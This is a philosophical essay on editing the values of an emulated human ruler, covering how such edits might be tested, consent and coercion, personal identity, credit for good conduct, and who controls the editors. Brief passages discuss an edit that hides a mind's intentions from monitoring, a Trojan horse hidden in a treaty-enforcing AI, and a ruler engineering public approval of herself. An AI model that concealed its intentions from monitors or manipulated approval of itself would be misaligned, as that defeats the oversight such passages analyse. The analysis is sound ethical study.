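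A method that passed this check might still miss the most serious plans, such as a plan to abolish elections. Nobody would have a recording of the administrator planning that, so the staff would have to hope that it would look like a recording of her planning to take a bribe. The edit might also have changed how her brain represents plans, so a method that worked on the unedited copies could misread the edited one. If the laboratory chose among edits by how innocent the recordings looked, it might select the edit that best hid her intentions from its method.

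Monitoring her thoughts in office could produce more false alarms than officials could investigate. If she ran a thousand times faster than a human and made 3,000 decisions per day of her own time, she would make three million per calendar day. A method that falsely flagged 1 percent of innocent decisions would then raise about 30,000 false alarms a day. Officials would soon start ignoring the alarms and could easily miss a real one. At human speed, there would be about 30 false alarms a day, which a small office could handle.

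### What a certificate could state

None of these methods could support the claim "This mind is safe." An honest certificate would have to specify the power it covered, how long it was valid and what failure rate the tests could not rule out. For instance, the assembly might certify that the emulation may divide the hospital budget for one year of her subjective time, under audit, and that her failure rate in this task is below 3 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence. The assembly would have to publish what it counted as a failure and how independent the tests were. It should also estimate how many minds with the same results would turn out to be unsafe, and admit how much of that estimate was guesswork.

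A certificate that an edited mind can be trusted should last no longer, in her own time, than the longest trial of her copies, because honesty may not hold up against power over time, as Bendahan and colleagues found in their money game. After trials that each lasted a year of the copies' own time, the certificate would expire within hours if she ran at full speed. It should also lapse if anyone edits her again, changes her speed or gives her a new power.

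The acceptable error rate depends on the power the emulated mind would be given. A stated rate of 3 in 10,000 might be tolerable for moving beds between hospitals, where an official could reverse a bad order the next day, but not for ordering the police to fire on a crowd.

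## Consent to being edited

An edit could pass every test and still wrong the administrator if she never agreed to it. Doctors need a competent patient's permission even for an operation they are sure will succeed. *Coercion and the Neurocorrective Offer* uses a well-known account by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, in which consent is valid if a competent person gives it intentionally, with understanding and without controlling influences. The administrator would need information about the edit, the capacity to weigh it and freedom from coercion. How much of each she has depends on when the laboratory asks her.

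Before the scan, the person to be emulated is a living adult with a lawyer and friends, but the laboratory can tell her very little. It cannot test an edit on her copies until it has scanned her, so she would be agreeing to a change that nobody has yet designed. After she wakes as an emulation, the laboratory can show her trial results, and she could think about them for two weeks of her own time while about 20 minutes pass in the region. But the laboratory now runs the computer she lives on. After the edit, she knows what it is like, but she has to judge it with a mind it has changed.

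| When the laboratory asks | Information | Capacity | Freedom from coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Poor, because nobody has tested the edit on her | Good, if she decides before her last illness | Good, unless refusing the edit also costs her the scan |
| After waking | Better, if trials on her copies have finished | Probably good, but a faulty scan could impair it | Weak, because the laboratory controls her computer |
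| After the edit | Best, because she has lived with it | In doubt, because the edit may have altered it | Weak, for the same reason as before |

She would therefore have to consent at least twice: before the scan, to being woken and asked, and after waking, to one particular edit.

### Choosing new values

Even from good trials, she cannot learn everything. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if a person cannot know what it is like until she has it and it changes her core preferences. Paul's main example is having a first child. *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* (Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon, 2023) explains why such experiences are a problem for the usual theory of rational choice. In that theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the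 option with the highest total. Someone facing a transformative experience does not know what value to give the outcome, or what her values will be when it arrives.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the administrator rates her present life at 8 out of 10 and a calmer life at 6, because she thinks her temper gets hospitals built. After the edit she would rate her old life at 4 and the calmer one at 9. Each version of her prefers to stay as she is. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves. Leaving out the past, if w is the weight on her present values, the edit is the better choice when

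6w + 9(1 − w) > 8w + 4(1 − w)

which is true if w is below about 0.71. Paul objects that this method treats a person's future self as somebody else, and that it assumes the two selves' ratings are comparable. An edit adds another difficulty, because the laboratory could influence the result. If it also made her so enthusiastic that she rated the calmer life at 10 and the old one at 0, the edit would win with any w below 0.83.

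Paul's critics think that people can know more about such choices than she allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several of their arguments. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence of what being a parent is like. The administrator has presumably had patient days, so a milder temper would not be completely unfamiliar to her, though a much stronger sense of fairness might be. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into but nobody can describe, and it seems rational to look into it anyway.

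The administrator's edited copies could give her reports of this kind. These would be better evidence than other parents' stories, because the copies had her memories and tastes until the edit. But if the box made people enjoy whatever they saw, nobody could learn about its contents from their reports. She should therefore ask what the copies did as well as whether they liked the change. For example, she might learn that they stopped shouting but also stopped answering letters from old friends.

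Accurate information can also fail to prepare someone. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon describe a patient, based on real cases, who had surgery for cancer of the tongue and mouth. The surgeons explained in depth how it would affect eating and speaking. Six months later the patient did not dispute this, but felt disappointed and resentful in a way that was hard to put into words. Longer consent forms would probably not have helped. The administrator's consent would be more meaningful if she could also change her mind after living with the edit for a while.

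### Editing as a condition of office

The assembly might appoint the administrator only if she accepts the edit. Philosophers have discussed a similar offer to criminals, who could leave prison early if they accepted a treatment that acts on the brain. Some critics say a prisoner cannot choose freely between the treatment and a full sentence. *Coercion and the Neurocorrective Offer* replies that a patient who will die without an operation has an even worse alternative, yet few people would say she cannot consent.

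Philosophers disagree about what else makes an offer coercive. Alan Wertheimer and Franklin Miller say coercion invalidates consent only if somebody threatens to violate a person's rights or to break an obligation to her. On their view, a state that has justly imprisoned a man does not coerce him by offering him a way out. David Zimmerman thinks an offer can be coercive if the person making it is actively keeping the recipient out of a situation she would strongly prefer. Joel Feinberg imagines a millionaire who offers to pay for an operation to save a woman's child if she becomes his mistress. Feinberg calls this offer coercive even though the millionaire did not make the child ill. Feinberg thinks her consent could still be valid, but would almost always be invalid if the millionaire had deliberately created her predicament.

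An applicant who can decline the edit and lose only the post has little to complain about, since nobody has a right to rule a region. Zimmerman's test might still count the offer as coercive, because the assembly is keeping her from ruling unedited, but it would then count many ordinary job requirements as coercive too. The administrator is in a harder position if the region will scan her only as its future ruler, because by refusing the edit she would also lose whatever survival the scan offers. The assembly would then be acting rather like Feinberg's millionaire, since it did not make her mortal but would be setting a condition on helping her survive. It could avoid this by promising to scan and run her whether or not she takes the post.

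The pressure is much worse if she is already running and the laboratory says it will stop her unless she agrees. The laboratory might call this an offer, because it never had to wake her and running her computer costs money. Robert Nozick imagined an owner who beats his slave every morning and one day promises not to if the slave does what he wants. The promise improves on what the slave expects, but it is a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat him. Similarly, a laboratory that has created a person who cannot live without its computer presumably owes her the use of it. If so, Wertheimer and Miller, Zimmerman, and Feinberg would all have reason to reject her consent.

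Pressure can be wrong without being coercive. *The Neurocorrective Offer and Manipulative Pressure* suggests that the state might exploit prisoners' vulnerability without invalidating their consent. The laboratory could similarly pressure the administrator by asking her about the edit in her first confused hour after waking, or by repeatedly reminding her that millions of people are waiting. To protect her, the region could pay an independent host to run her before anyone mentions the edit. It should also slow her to human speed while she consults her lawyer.

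### Approval after the edit

The laboratory might ask the edited emulation whether she is glad about the change and treat a yes as sufficient consent. Bradley and Saad describe a "start-up problem" with this: if a developer shapes a mind until it consents, the consent comes too late to authorize the shaping. They also object to consent that rests on earlier deception or brainwashing, even if the consent is sincere.

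If a person approves of an edit only after it is made, her approval comes too late to be permission, but it may still be evidence that the edit was good. It is evidence only if people are more likely to approve of a good edit than a bad one. Suppose that half of all edits like hers are good, and that 90 percent of people approve afterwards of a good edit and 30 percent of a bad one. Her approval would then raise the chance that her edit was good from 50 to 75 percent, and her disapproval would lower it to 12.5 percent. But if the edit makes people content with anything, so that 95 percent approve whether it was good or bad, her approval leaves the chance at 50 percent.

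The laboratory could look for signs that the edit had produced the approval. It could ask her about unrelated proposals she used to reject, such as closing a clinic she had fought to keep open. If she now approved of those too, the edit might just have made her agreeable. The laboratory could also restart her unedited self from the saved state and show her what the edited version had done and why. The unedited administrator's approval would count for more, because the edit could not have caused it.

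A rule requiring approval both before and after the edit would catch some mistakes. If the administrator, like the patient with mouth cancer, agreed beforehand but hated the result, the laboratory would have to offer to reverse the edit. The rule would also block some good edits. A judge who saw nothing wrong with his racism would refuse a change he might later be grateful for. The assembly can accept that loss, because it can appoint another judge.

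The rule works less well against a bad edit that leaves its subject pleased. It also fails if the laboratory makes the edit in small steps. The administrator might agree to become slightly more patient, the resulting mind might agree to a little more, and after ten steps she might be someone who never contradicts a minister. The original administrator might have been horrified by that result, even though each version approved of the next. The laboratory would need the unedited administrator to approve the total change after seeing the record of its effects. It should also get the edited version's approval before she takes office, because a ruler who could lose her post by admitting regret has a reason to hide it.

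### When the edited mind refuses to go back

Suppose the administrator agrees to the edit but leaves written instructions that the laboratory must restore her to the state it saved before the edit if her friends find that she has stopped caring about people in the region's remote valleys. After six months of trials at human speed, before she has taken office, her friends report that this has happened. She refuses to be restored, saying that her earlier self was sentimental and that restoration would destroy six months of her life.

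Her instructions resemble an advance directive, a document in which a person says how doctors should treat her if she can no longer decide for herself. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that doctors should respect such wishes even if the patient now has dementia and seems happy, because her earlier self could judge what mattered in her life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that people cannot foresee how they will experience dementia, and that the patient as she is now has interests of her own.

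This conflict has reached the courts in the Netherlands. In 2016 a Dutch doctor euthanized a woman with advanced dementia who had asked for it in writing years earlier. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and her family held her when she moved during the procedure. The courts cleared the doctor, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that doctors may follow such a written request in cases of advanced dementia.

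Unlike that patient, the edited administrator can still reason. Advance directives normally take effect only when someone has lost capacity, and a competent patient can cancel hers. If the laboratory followed that rule, the edited administrator's wishes would override the instructions she gave before the edit. Those instructions then couldn't protect her against damage like patient EVR's, which left his intelligence and moral knowledge intact. Doctors treating the Parkinson's patient who became manic under stimulation could ask him to decide with the current off, because mania is a recognized illness. Nobody has shown that the administrator is ill in either state.

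Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian is a closer comparison. The man will one day inherit a fortune and fears that he will lose his socialist ideals. In the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, he asks his wife to think that he has ceased to exist if he loses them. In Parfit's full version, he also signs a document that will give his land to the peasants and that only she can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it. He limits what his later self can do with the land, but he does not ask anyone to kill that self.

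The administrator's instructions could work the same way. Once the friends she had named agreed that she had changed, the edited version would lose her claim to the office. The laboratory would restart the earlier version from the saved state and let the edited one live on as a private person. The two would have to split the administrator's savings, and the edited version could fairly complain that someone who had never lived her life had decided her career. But she would keep that life, and she never had a right to the office.

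### Compulsory and secret edits

All of this assumes that the administrator is allowed to refuse. In 2008 Persson and Savulescu argued that safe moral enhancements should be compulsory, "like education or fluoride in the water" (quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*). They reasoned that the people who most need such treatment are the least likely to choose it. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* notes that they later moved away from this position.

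Others would compel only particular people. *Cultivating conscience* (Tuck and Glenn, 2021) defends compulsory treatment for some adolescents and young adults with conduct disorder or antisocial personality disorder, who repeatedly violate other people's rights. It appeals to public safety, and requires proven treatments, continuing review of each case and accountability. *The moral bioenhancement of psychopaths* (Sirgiovanni and Garasic, 2020) describes Luca Malatesti and Elvio Baccarini's view that coercing psychopaths can be justified only by reasons drawn from the psychopath's own outlook. The administrator fits neither argument well. She threatens nobody unless the assembly gives her power, and if her own values favour the edit, the assembly can ask for her consent.

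In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, the philosopher Parker Crutchfield argues that if moral bioenhancement ought to be compulsory, even its recipients should not know about it. He assumes that it is safe, effective and necessary to prevent a global catastrophe. Doctors might give it to children along with their vaccines, without telling the parents. Nobody could then evade it, so the state would not have to punish anyone for refusing, and nobody would suffer from knowing about it. People would also find it easier to accept their new values as their own. Crutchfield concedes that a covert program would be less transparent, might be worse for trust, and could destabilize society if discovered. He also allows that readers who think secret enhancement is wrong could conclude that compulsory enhancement is wrong too.

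Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, replies that people can refuse a treatment only if they know about it. Under an open programme, they could at least refuse and accept the penalty. Hiding a restriction from people only makes them believe they are freer. The gain from secrecy may also be small, since only about 3 percent of people in the United Kingdom had refused a Covid vaccine in the summer of 2021. Austin-Eames doubts that reaching them would have justified disguising the Covid vaccine as a flu vaccine.

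The case for secrecy is weaker still for a single emulation. The laboratory could edit her stored state whether or not she knew, so it would not need secrecy to stop her from evading the edit. The edit could also work if she knew about it. Crutchfield worries that people who knew the source of their new values might reject them, but Austin-Eames doubts that anyone can discard a deeply held value just by learning where it came from.

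Editing an emulation secretly would also create dangers. She could not warn the laboratory of side effects if she did not know it had changed her. Voters could not ask who had chosen her new values, and anyone who knew the secret could blackmail the assembly. If she ran very fast and had access to her saved states, she might compare them and find the edit. She would then command the police and have a justified grievance against the people who had altered her.

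### The people she would govern

Millions of people would live with the administrator's decisions, and they have not consented either. Their strong claim not to live under an unsafe ruler entitles them to deny her the office, but not to edit her mind by force. Persson and Savulescu think that preventing harm to victims can justify limits on freedom. Suppose that the region has three million people and that a compulsory edit would cut the chance of her ruining all their lives from 2 percent to 1 percent. The expected number of victims would fall from 60,000 to 30,000, and her wish to leave her temper unedited seems to count for little against that. But the assembly could bring the number down to zero without editing her, by not appointing her.

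The same is true if she becomes dangerous after taking office and refuses an edit. Anyone able to edit her against her will already controls the computer she runs on, and could pause her or cut her off from the government instead. If nobody has that control, nobody could enforce a law requiring her to accept an edit.

The public cannot consent to the administrator's rule as a patient consents to an operation. The assembly can vote on the public's behalf, but some people will have opposed her, and children will have had no say. The public would also be choosing something nobody has experienced, a ruler who thinks a thousand times faster than they do. A vote to confirm her after a trial period would let people change their minds, as the administrator should be able to do about her edit. But if she controlled the schools and broadcasters by then, she might have produced their approval herself,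 just as the edit might have produced hers.

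## Whether the edited emulation is still the same person

The assembly chose the administrator for her character and record, and people who vote to confirm her will assume they know her. Whether she would still exist after a scan and an edit depends on what "the same person" means. *Enhancement and Identity* argues that debates about enhancing people often confuse being the same individual with having the same life story. At least four questions need separating.

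The most basic question is whether the emulation is numerically identical to the original, meaning that they are the same individual and not just exactly alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with qualitative identity, or likeness, which comes in degrees. Two poodles are more alike than a poodle and a Great Dane, but they are still two dogs. DRZE's *Numerical identity* explains that people rely on numerical identity when they count things. It therefore has no degrees, and nobody could be 80 percent the administrator in this sense.

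Before the scan, the administrator would also want to know whether the emulation's life would give her what she values in survival. Her friends would ask whether its character was recognisably hers. Lawyers and voters would have to decide whether it was bound by her promises, owned her property and held her mandate to govern. These questions can have different answers. Urminsky and Bartels point out that a woman may say she lost her grandmother long ago and also say she visited her today, without feeling inconsistent. The grandmother's character has faded, but she is the same individual and still owns her house.

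### Three accounts of survival

On a bodily account, a person is a living body, or at least a living brain, and lasts only as long as that body or brain does. Scanning destroys the brain, so the administrator dies and the emulation is somebody new. This would be true even of a perfect copy, so editing the emulation doesn't change whether it is the same person.

On psychological accounts, a person survives if their memories, intentions and character continue, so the unedited emulation would be the administrator, provided that copying counts as continuity. Making its temper milder would leave nearly everything else intact, but changing its values and memories might not preserve enough for it to remain the same person.

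On Marya Schechtman's narrative account in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), people become persons by understanding their lives as a continuing story, which has to fit the facts. She was mainly explaining what makes a trait or an action somebody's own, so her account is more about character than numerical identity. The administrator could easily fit a light edit into her own story, in which she used to shout at people, regretted it and had it changed. A secret edit would make that story false at an important point.

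| Account | Unedited emulation | Emulation with a milder temper | Emulation with new values and altered memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | A new individual | A new individual | A new individual |
| Psychological | The administrator, if copying is an acceptable way to continue | The administrator, on the same condition | Probably someone else, or no clear answer |
| Narrative | Her story continues, with a death and a scan in it | Her story continues, if she knows about the edit | Her story breaks off, unless she can explain why she wanted the change |

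Test copies are a problem for the psychological account. If the administrator is numerically identical to each of two copies, the copies must be identical to each other, yet one could be asleep while the other is awake. Some philosophers therefore add that a person survives only if she has a single successor. But then the administrator's survival could depend on whether a technician had started another copy elsewhere. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that nothing so important could depend on that. He concluded that numerical identity is not what matters in survival, and that having one's psychology continue in a copy is about as good as ordinary survival.

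Kent thinks that Parfit may be right but that science could still change people's minds. Before anyone knew about DNA, a person might reasonably have said that being a child's father meant only acting as the father and being accepted as one. Genetics then added a further fact that many people care about. A future theory of consciousness might likewise persuade people that a person can have only one successor, or that an emulation on an ordinary computer is never the person scanned.

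In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum distinguishes whether a brain's wiring diagram would reproduce its owner's psychology from whether it would preserve the owner. Emulation could produce a useful intelligence even if it did not preserve the original person. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 22 people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival. Respondents thought emulation was the method most likely to arrive first but were divided over whether it would really revive anyone. The administrator should hear about this disagreement before she volunteers. The assembly can appoint the emulation without resolving the disagreement, because it is allowed to appoint a new person.

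### A hundred small edits

Nichols sets out Parfit's distinction between psychological connectedness and psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct connections, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and it comes in degrees. Parfit counted it as strong if the number of connections is at least half the number that hold from one day to the next in almost everyone's life. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. An old woman who remembers nothing of her childhood can still be continuous with the child, because each year of her life connects strongly with the next.

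Suppose, with an invented figure, that each edit preserves 95 percent of the connections that remain between the emulation and the unedited administrator. Leaving aside ordinary forgetting, the proportion remaining after n edits is

C = 0.95ⁿ

C, the connectedness to the unedited administrator, is 51 percent after 13 edits and 49 percent after 14, so it stops being strong at the fourteenth edit. After 100 edits it is about 0.6 percent. Yet every version is strongly connected to the one before it, so the hundredth is still psychologically continuous with her. Connectedness is the better guide for the assembly, because her thirty-year record helps to predict an edited version's conduct only if the traits behind that record remain.

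It would be odd, though, if the fourteenth edit killed her and the thirteenth had not. Parfit used a thought experiment called the combined spectrum to test whether such a boundary exists. He imagined surgeons replacing some of his cells with cells like those of the actress Greta Garbo at the age of 30. Replacing very few would leave Parfit slightly changed, while replacing them all would produce a copy of Garbo with nothing of Parfit left. He found it hard to believe that a few more cells, somewhere in between, would make the difference between his living and dying. He concluded that in the middle cases someone could know exactly how much of him remained, and there would be no further fact about whether the person was him.

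Engineers could come closer to this experiment with an emulation, because they could change its stored numbers a few at a time. They might not find a smooth range of people, because a half-and-half mixture of two brains' connections might not think coherently, much as averaged settings left Emma's mind barely coherent in Bradley and Saad's story. But small moral edits could leave a functioning person at every step, so such breakdowns would not show where one person ends and another begins. The assembly would have to choose a limit, as countries choose a voting age even though judgement matures gradually.

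### Which changes seem to replace a person

Ordinary people think some mental changes affect a person's identity more than others. In *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014), 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant who receives replacement brain tissue after a car crash. They rated their agreement that he was "still Jim" from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average rating was 2.3 if he thought and acted as before, 3.7 if he had lost his memories and 4.8 if he had lost his moral conscience.

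Another of their experiments resembles the laboratory's offer. They asked 209 people to imagine pills that each permanently removed one trait and affected nothing else, then to rate how much each pill would change a person, from 0 to 100 percent. Ratings averaged 61 for moral traits, 52 for other personality traits and 39 for memories. Removing "being a jerk" scored 64, the same as removing empathy for people who suffer, while forgetting how to ride a bicycle scored 20. The administrator's friends might therefore see milder manners as a big change even if they welcomed it. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in a register of repeated experiments, lists a successful replication of the research in 2025.

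Real illness shows a similar pattern. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses, close to patients with one of three diseases. The respondents rated how far the patient was still the same person underneath, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.2 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement, 3.4 for Alzheimer's disease and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour. The diseases had disrupted daily life to similar degrees.

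In a statistical model of all the patients, moral change was by far the strongest predictor of whether a patient seemed like a different person (a standardized coefficient of 0.73). Loss of language had a small effect (0.15), and memory loss had no measurable effect. But the same volunteers judged both the patient's morals and identity. A woman who feels her husband has become a stranger may also judge his honesty more harshly.

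Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, tested whether the direction of a moral change affects whether people think someone is still the same person. He gave 140 people a story in which Gage's accident turned him either from extremely kind to extremely cruel or from cruel to kind. They answered on a scale from 1 (one person had changed) to 7 (the original Gage had died and somebody else now existed). The average was 3.26 when he got worse and 2.61 when he improved, a modest difference (d = 0.36). Tobia found a similar difference, 3.63 against 2.85, with 140 other people and Parfit's story of the Russian who fears losing his ideals. All four averages were on the "same person" side of the scale.

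*Investigating the Moral Self* reports that moral change, whether for better or worse, disturbed people's sense of someone's identity more than memory loss did. But morality may matter only indirectly. Taylor, Kalbach and Rose report from three studies that judgments of identity depended directly on whether a person kept his purpose, which for a character called Stanley was computer hacking. If they are right, an edit that accidentally removed the administrator's ambition to run good hospitals might make her seem more of a stranger than one that made her kinder.

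### One person or two

Starmans and Bloom (2018), in *Nothing Personal*, objected that many of these experiments confuse similarity with identity. De Freitas and several co-authors (2018) replied that people do regard moral goodness as the quality that defines a person, and so believe that the original person no longer exists once it is removed.

Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, in *One—But Not the Same*, tested the objection by repeating Tobia's experiment and also asking how many people the story describes, apart from the doctors and the two characters who argue about it. Tobia's effect appeared again among the 268 people whose answers they analysed (3.32 against 2.65). But 92 percent counted one person when Gage got worse, and 93 percent did when he improved. Those who said he wasn't the same person apparently meant that he had changed a lot, as one might say of a friend after a life-changing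 year abroad. Vilius Dranseika, Nichols and Strohminger later reached a similar conclusion in Lithuanian, which has separate words for being one and the same and for being alike.

This is strong evidence against reading the earlier results as beliefs about death and replacement. Even if everyone had counted two people, they could have been wrong. Tobia points out that if the direction of a change is irrelevant to identity, intuitions that depend on it are poor evidence about identity. His example is the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery makes a mentally disabled man, Charlie, highly intelligent before he declines again. Readers tend to think he is still Charlie after the improvement but see the decline as a kind of death, although it leaves him much as he began.

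The region's public might react to the administrator in the same way. If an edit made her kinder and the laboratory later reversed it because of side effects, people might mourn the kinder ruler and reject the original as an impostor. These reactions would matter politically whether or not she was still the same person. In the dementia survey, relationships had deteriorated most when the patient seemed like a different person, and voters who felt that way about their ruler might stop obeying her. Her supporters could also misuse the feeling by insisting that the "real" administrator would never have made a cruel decision that she had just made.

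### Promises, property and the mandate

Tobia notes that even a Gage who had changed for the worse would still seem to own the same house and owe the same taxes. He suggests that such obligations may depend on legal identity, which is separate from numerical identity. The region could define a legal identity for emulations.

Promises should remain binding after almost any edit, because otherwise a debtor could escape his debts by having himself edited. The administrator could leave her property to the emulation in her will, even if the law regarded it as a new person. She would also have to specify who inherits what if there are several copies, since they could not each inherit all of it.

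A mandate is different because the assembly gave it to her because of her character. Any edit large enough to make her a better ruler would also call for a new vote. Whether she holds a mandate after the edit therefore doesn't depend on whether she is numerically the same person.

### A better self or a different one

People who welcome an edit may say that it brought out who the administrator really was. In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described a patient, Tess, who became confident and sociable on Prozac. After coming off it, she complained that she was no longer herself, even though she had lived most of her life without the drug.

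Observers also tend to believe that a person's true self is one they would approve of. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported this in 2014, and Lee and Feldman's *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025) repeated two of their experiments with 803 Americans. Participants read about people who had changed, such as a neglectful parent who became a caring one, and judged whether the change reflected the person's deepest self or only something superficial learned from others. They attributed improvements to the true self more than they did deteriorations. The difference accounted for about 20 percent of the relevant variation in answers, roughly half the original estimate.

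Liberals also tended to see a true self in changes towards liberal values, and conservatives in changes towards conservative ones. This political effect was much larger than in the original experiment (35 percent compared with 4 percent). If the administrator's new sense of fairness led her to tax the rich more heavily, voters on the left might say the edit had revealed her true self, while voters on the right might say it had made her a different person.

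A claim that an edit revealed her true self is therefore weak evidence that it did. Her conduct before the edit is better evidence. For example, if she regularly apologized after outbursts, she had already disowned her temper.

How the edit is made may matter too. In *Moral Enhancement: Do Means Matter Morally?* (2015), Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer compared direct interventions, which act on the brain, with indirect ones such as education. They argued that the important difference is whether the person takes an active part, because a passive change may alter who she is before she notices. They accepted passive interventions with safeguards. For the administrator, one safeguard would be to make the edit in stages at human speed, with time between stages for her to talk to old friends and the option to reject the next stage.

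### Credit for good conduct

If the edited administrator governs fairly, some people will say the laboratory deserves the credit. Philosophers test this kind of claim with stories about manipulation. In *Living without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom imagines that Professor Plum kills a woman for his own advantage after weighing his reasons in the normal way. In one version, neuroscientists steer his reasoning as he decides. In others, they programmed him at the start of his life to be selfish, or his community trained him to be. In the most ordinary version, his selfishness comes from prior causes that nobody planned.

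Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not to blame when neuroscientists steer him. He sees no difference between any version and the next that could make Plum blameworthy, and concludes that people whose choices follow from prior causes never truly deserve blame or praise. If he is right, and everyone's choices follow from prior causes, neither the edited administrator nor anyone else deserves credit. Some of his opponents accept that Plum is to blame in every version, because he reasons normally and acts on his own desires. On that view, the edited administrator could deserve full credit.

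An edit makes a special difference to responsibility only if responsibility depends on how a person acquired her values. Alfred Mele defends that view with the case of Sally, a very kind woman. Manipulators secretly give her a killer's values overnight, and she kills a neighbour the next day. Mele thinks she is not responsible. By the same reasoning, a cruel person who was made kind overnight would deserve no credit for acting kindly.

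The administrator, unlike Sally, would have asked for the change. She would resemble a man who takes a drug that makes alcohol sickening. He deserves credit for taking it, though perhaps less for each sober evening that follows. She could earn more credit by doing things the edit did not make easy, such as admitting a mistake that might cost her the office. She could not fairly blame the laboratory for every harsh decision, because she accepted the edit and then accepted power. If the laboratory had hidden a side effect from her, it would share the blame.

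Voters can dismiss her without first settling what she deserves, just as a pilot who becomes dangerous through no fault of his own still has to stop flying.

### Whether humans would still be in charge

Some people might accept rule by emulations because, unlike rule by an artificial intelligence, it seems to keep humans in charge. Emulations would not be biologically human, since they have no cells or DNA. But the administrator's emulation would still be human in origin after an edit weakened its temper, because its memories, language and affections came from a human life.

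Having developed from a human is, by itself, a weak basis for calling an emulation a human leader. The emulation that had gone through a hundred small edits would also have developed from a human by unbroken steps, yet it would keep less than 1 percent of its connections to her. A ruler who lived through 4,000 years in a four-year term might change as much without any edits. A claim of human leadership therefore needs some limit on how much the mind has changed in total, whether through editing or experience. The number of humans the leaders come from also matters. If ten thousand officials all started from one edited state, the government would reflect the character of one woman after a laboratory had altered it.

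People who want human leaders probably also want leaders who share their needs and whom they can remove. The emulation would never need hospital care, though it might remember needing it. Whether the region's three million people could remove it would depend on who controlled its computers, its saved states and the tools for editing it.

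## Who controls the editing and how power is handed over

A minister who wants the administrator to favour his district has to persuade her at every budget, but an unelected engineer who edits her has to succeed only once. If the engineer makes her slightly more patient with builders than with nurses, he changes policy on every building site and hospital ward in the region for as long as she rules.

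The novelist C. S. Lewis, in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), expected power over human nature to mean a few hundred people ruling billions, including later generations who had no say. With an emulated ruler, a few engineers could gain similar power by changing a single mind. To show how vulnerable an emulation would be, Chomanski imagines a person with a hidden, indestructible implant. Whoever holds the remote control can alter that person's mood, intelligence or personality, or kill them. If the person with the implant governed three million people, whoever held the remote control would govern them too.

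### Who edits the editors

The case for editing the administrator starts from the claim that ordinary people cannot be trusted with great power. But designing a ruler's character also takes great power, and the laboratory's staff are ordinary people. If the staff need editing first, someone unedited has to edit them. Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won’t Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To*, raised this difficulty against Persson and Savulescu, arguing that the moral defects that make enhancement desirable also stop people from choosing it well. Chomanski sees the same problem in laws to protect emulations, because the people who write and enforce these laws will be no better than the people the laws are meant to restrain.

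The regress is less of a problem when people recognize their own faults. A man who drinks too much can give his car keys to a friend before the party, and a bad-tempered engineer can help make someone else patient. The regress remains just as serious for faults that the editors share without noticing, such as contempt for a minority none of them belongs to.

The assembly could require several bodies to approve an edit, such as a court, the opposition parties, a patients' association, a doctors' union and the administrator's unedited self. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests giving the unedited self a veto. If each of the five would wrongly approve a harmful edit one time in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, all five would approve it only one time in 100,000. If each would also wrongly block a good edit one time in ten, a good edit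 would pass 59 percent of the time, which seems acceptable. But their mistakes would be closely related if all five relied on the laboratory's account of its own trials.

The laboratory would also know far more than the bodies checking it. Bostrom and Shulman discuss this problem in the case of rival states that jointly build an AI to enforce a treaty, where the more skilled side could hide a "Trojan horse" in the AI. They suggest that the less skilled side design the AI and the more skilled side only inspect and accept it. In the region, scientists chosen by the opposition could design the edit, if they were able to make one that worked.

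Publishing the specification would let outsiders criticize it before anyone applied it. Inspectors could compare the edited file with the original and confirm that the laboratory had changed only the numbers it listed, but this would not show them what the changes do. Publishing the files would be reckless, because anyone could then run her. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that open methods would make emulation safer if people can secure the computers, but might make it more dangerous if they cannot. Bostrom and Shulman propose digital inspectors that would examine everything, report any crime and then discard their memories of the rest.

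Editors could also correct only faults that nearly every moral view condemns, such as cruelty. That would rule out the most partisan edits, but people who agree on a trait may still disagree about how much of it a ruler should have. Sparrow points out in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* that a stronger sense of justice might make it harder to meet special obligations to one's family or religious community, which some cultures consider central to a good life.

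The most modest policy would be to restore the administrator to an earlier state without pushing her values in a new direction. The laboratory could repair a scanning fault, or undo the effects of a year of flattery. *Superintelligence 22*, a set of reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives a reason for this restraint. It expresses doubt that anything like a drug could turn a slightly mistaken idea of human happiness into a truer one, and suggests that anyone who could make such a drug would probably already know how to specify values in general. But somebody still has to choose which earlier state counts as healthy. An engineer who preferred the administrator as she was when she cut taxes could call returning her to that state a repair.

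### Loyalty presented as morality

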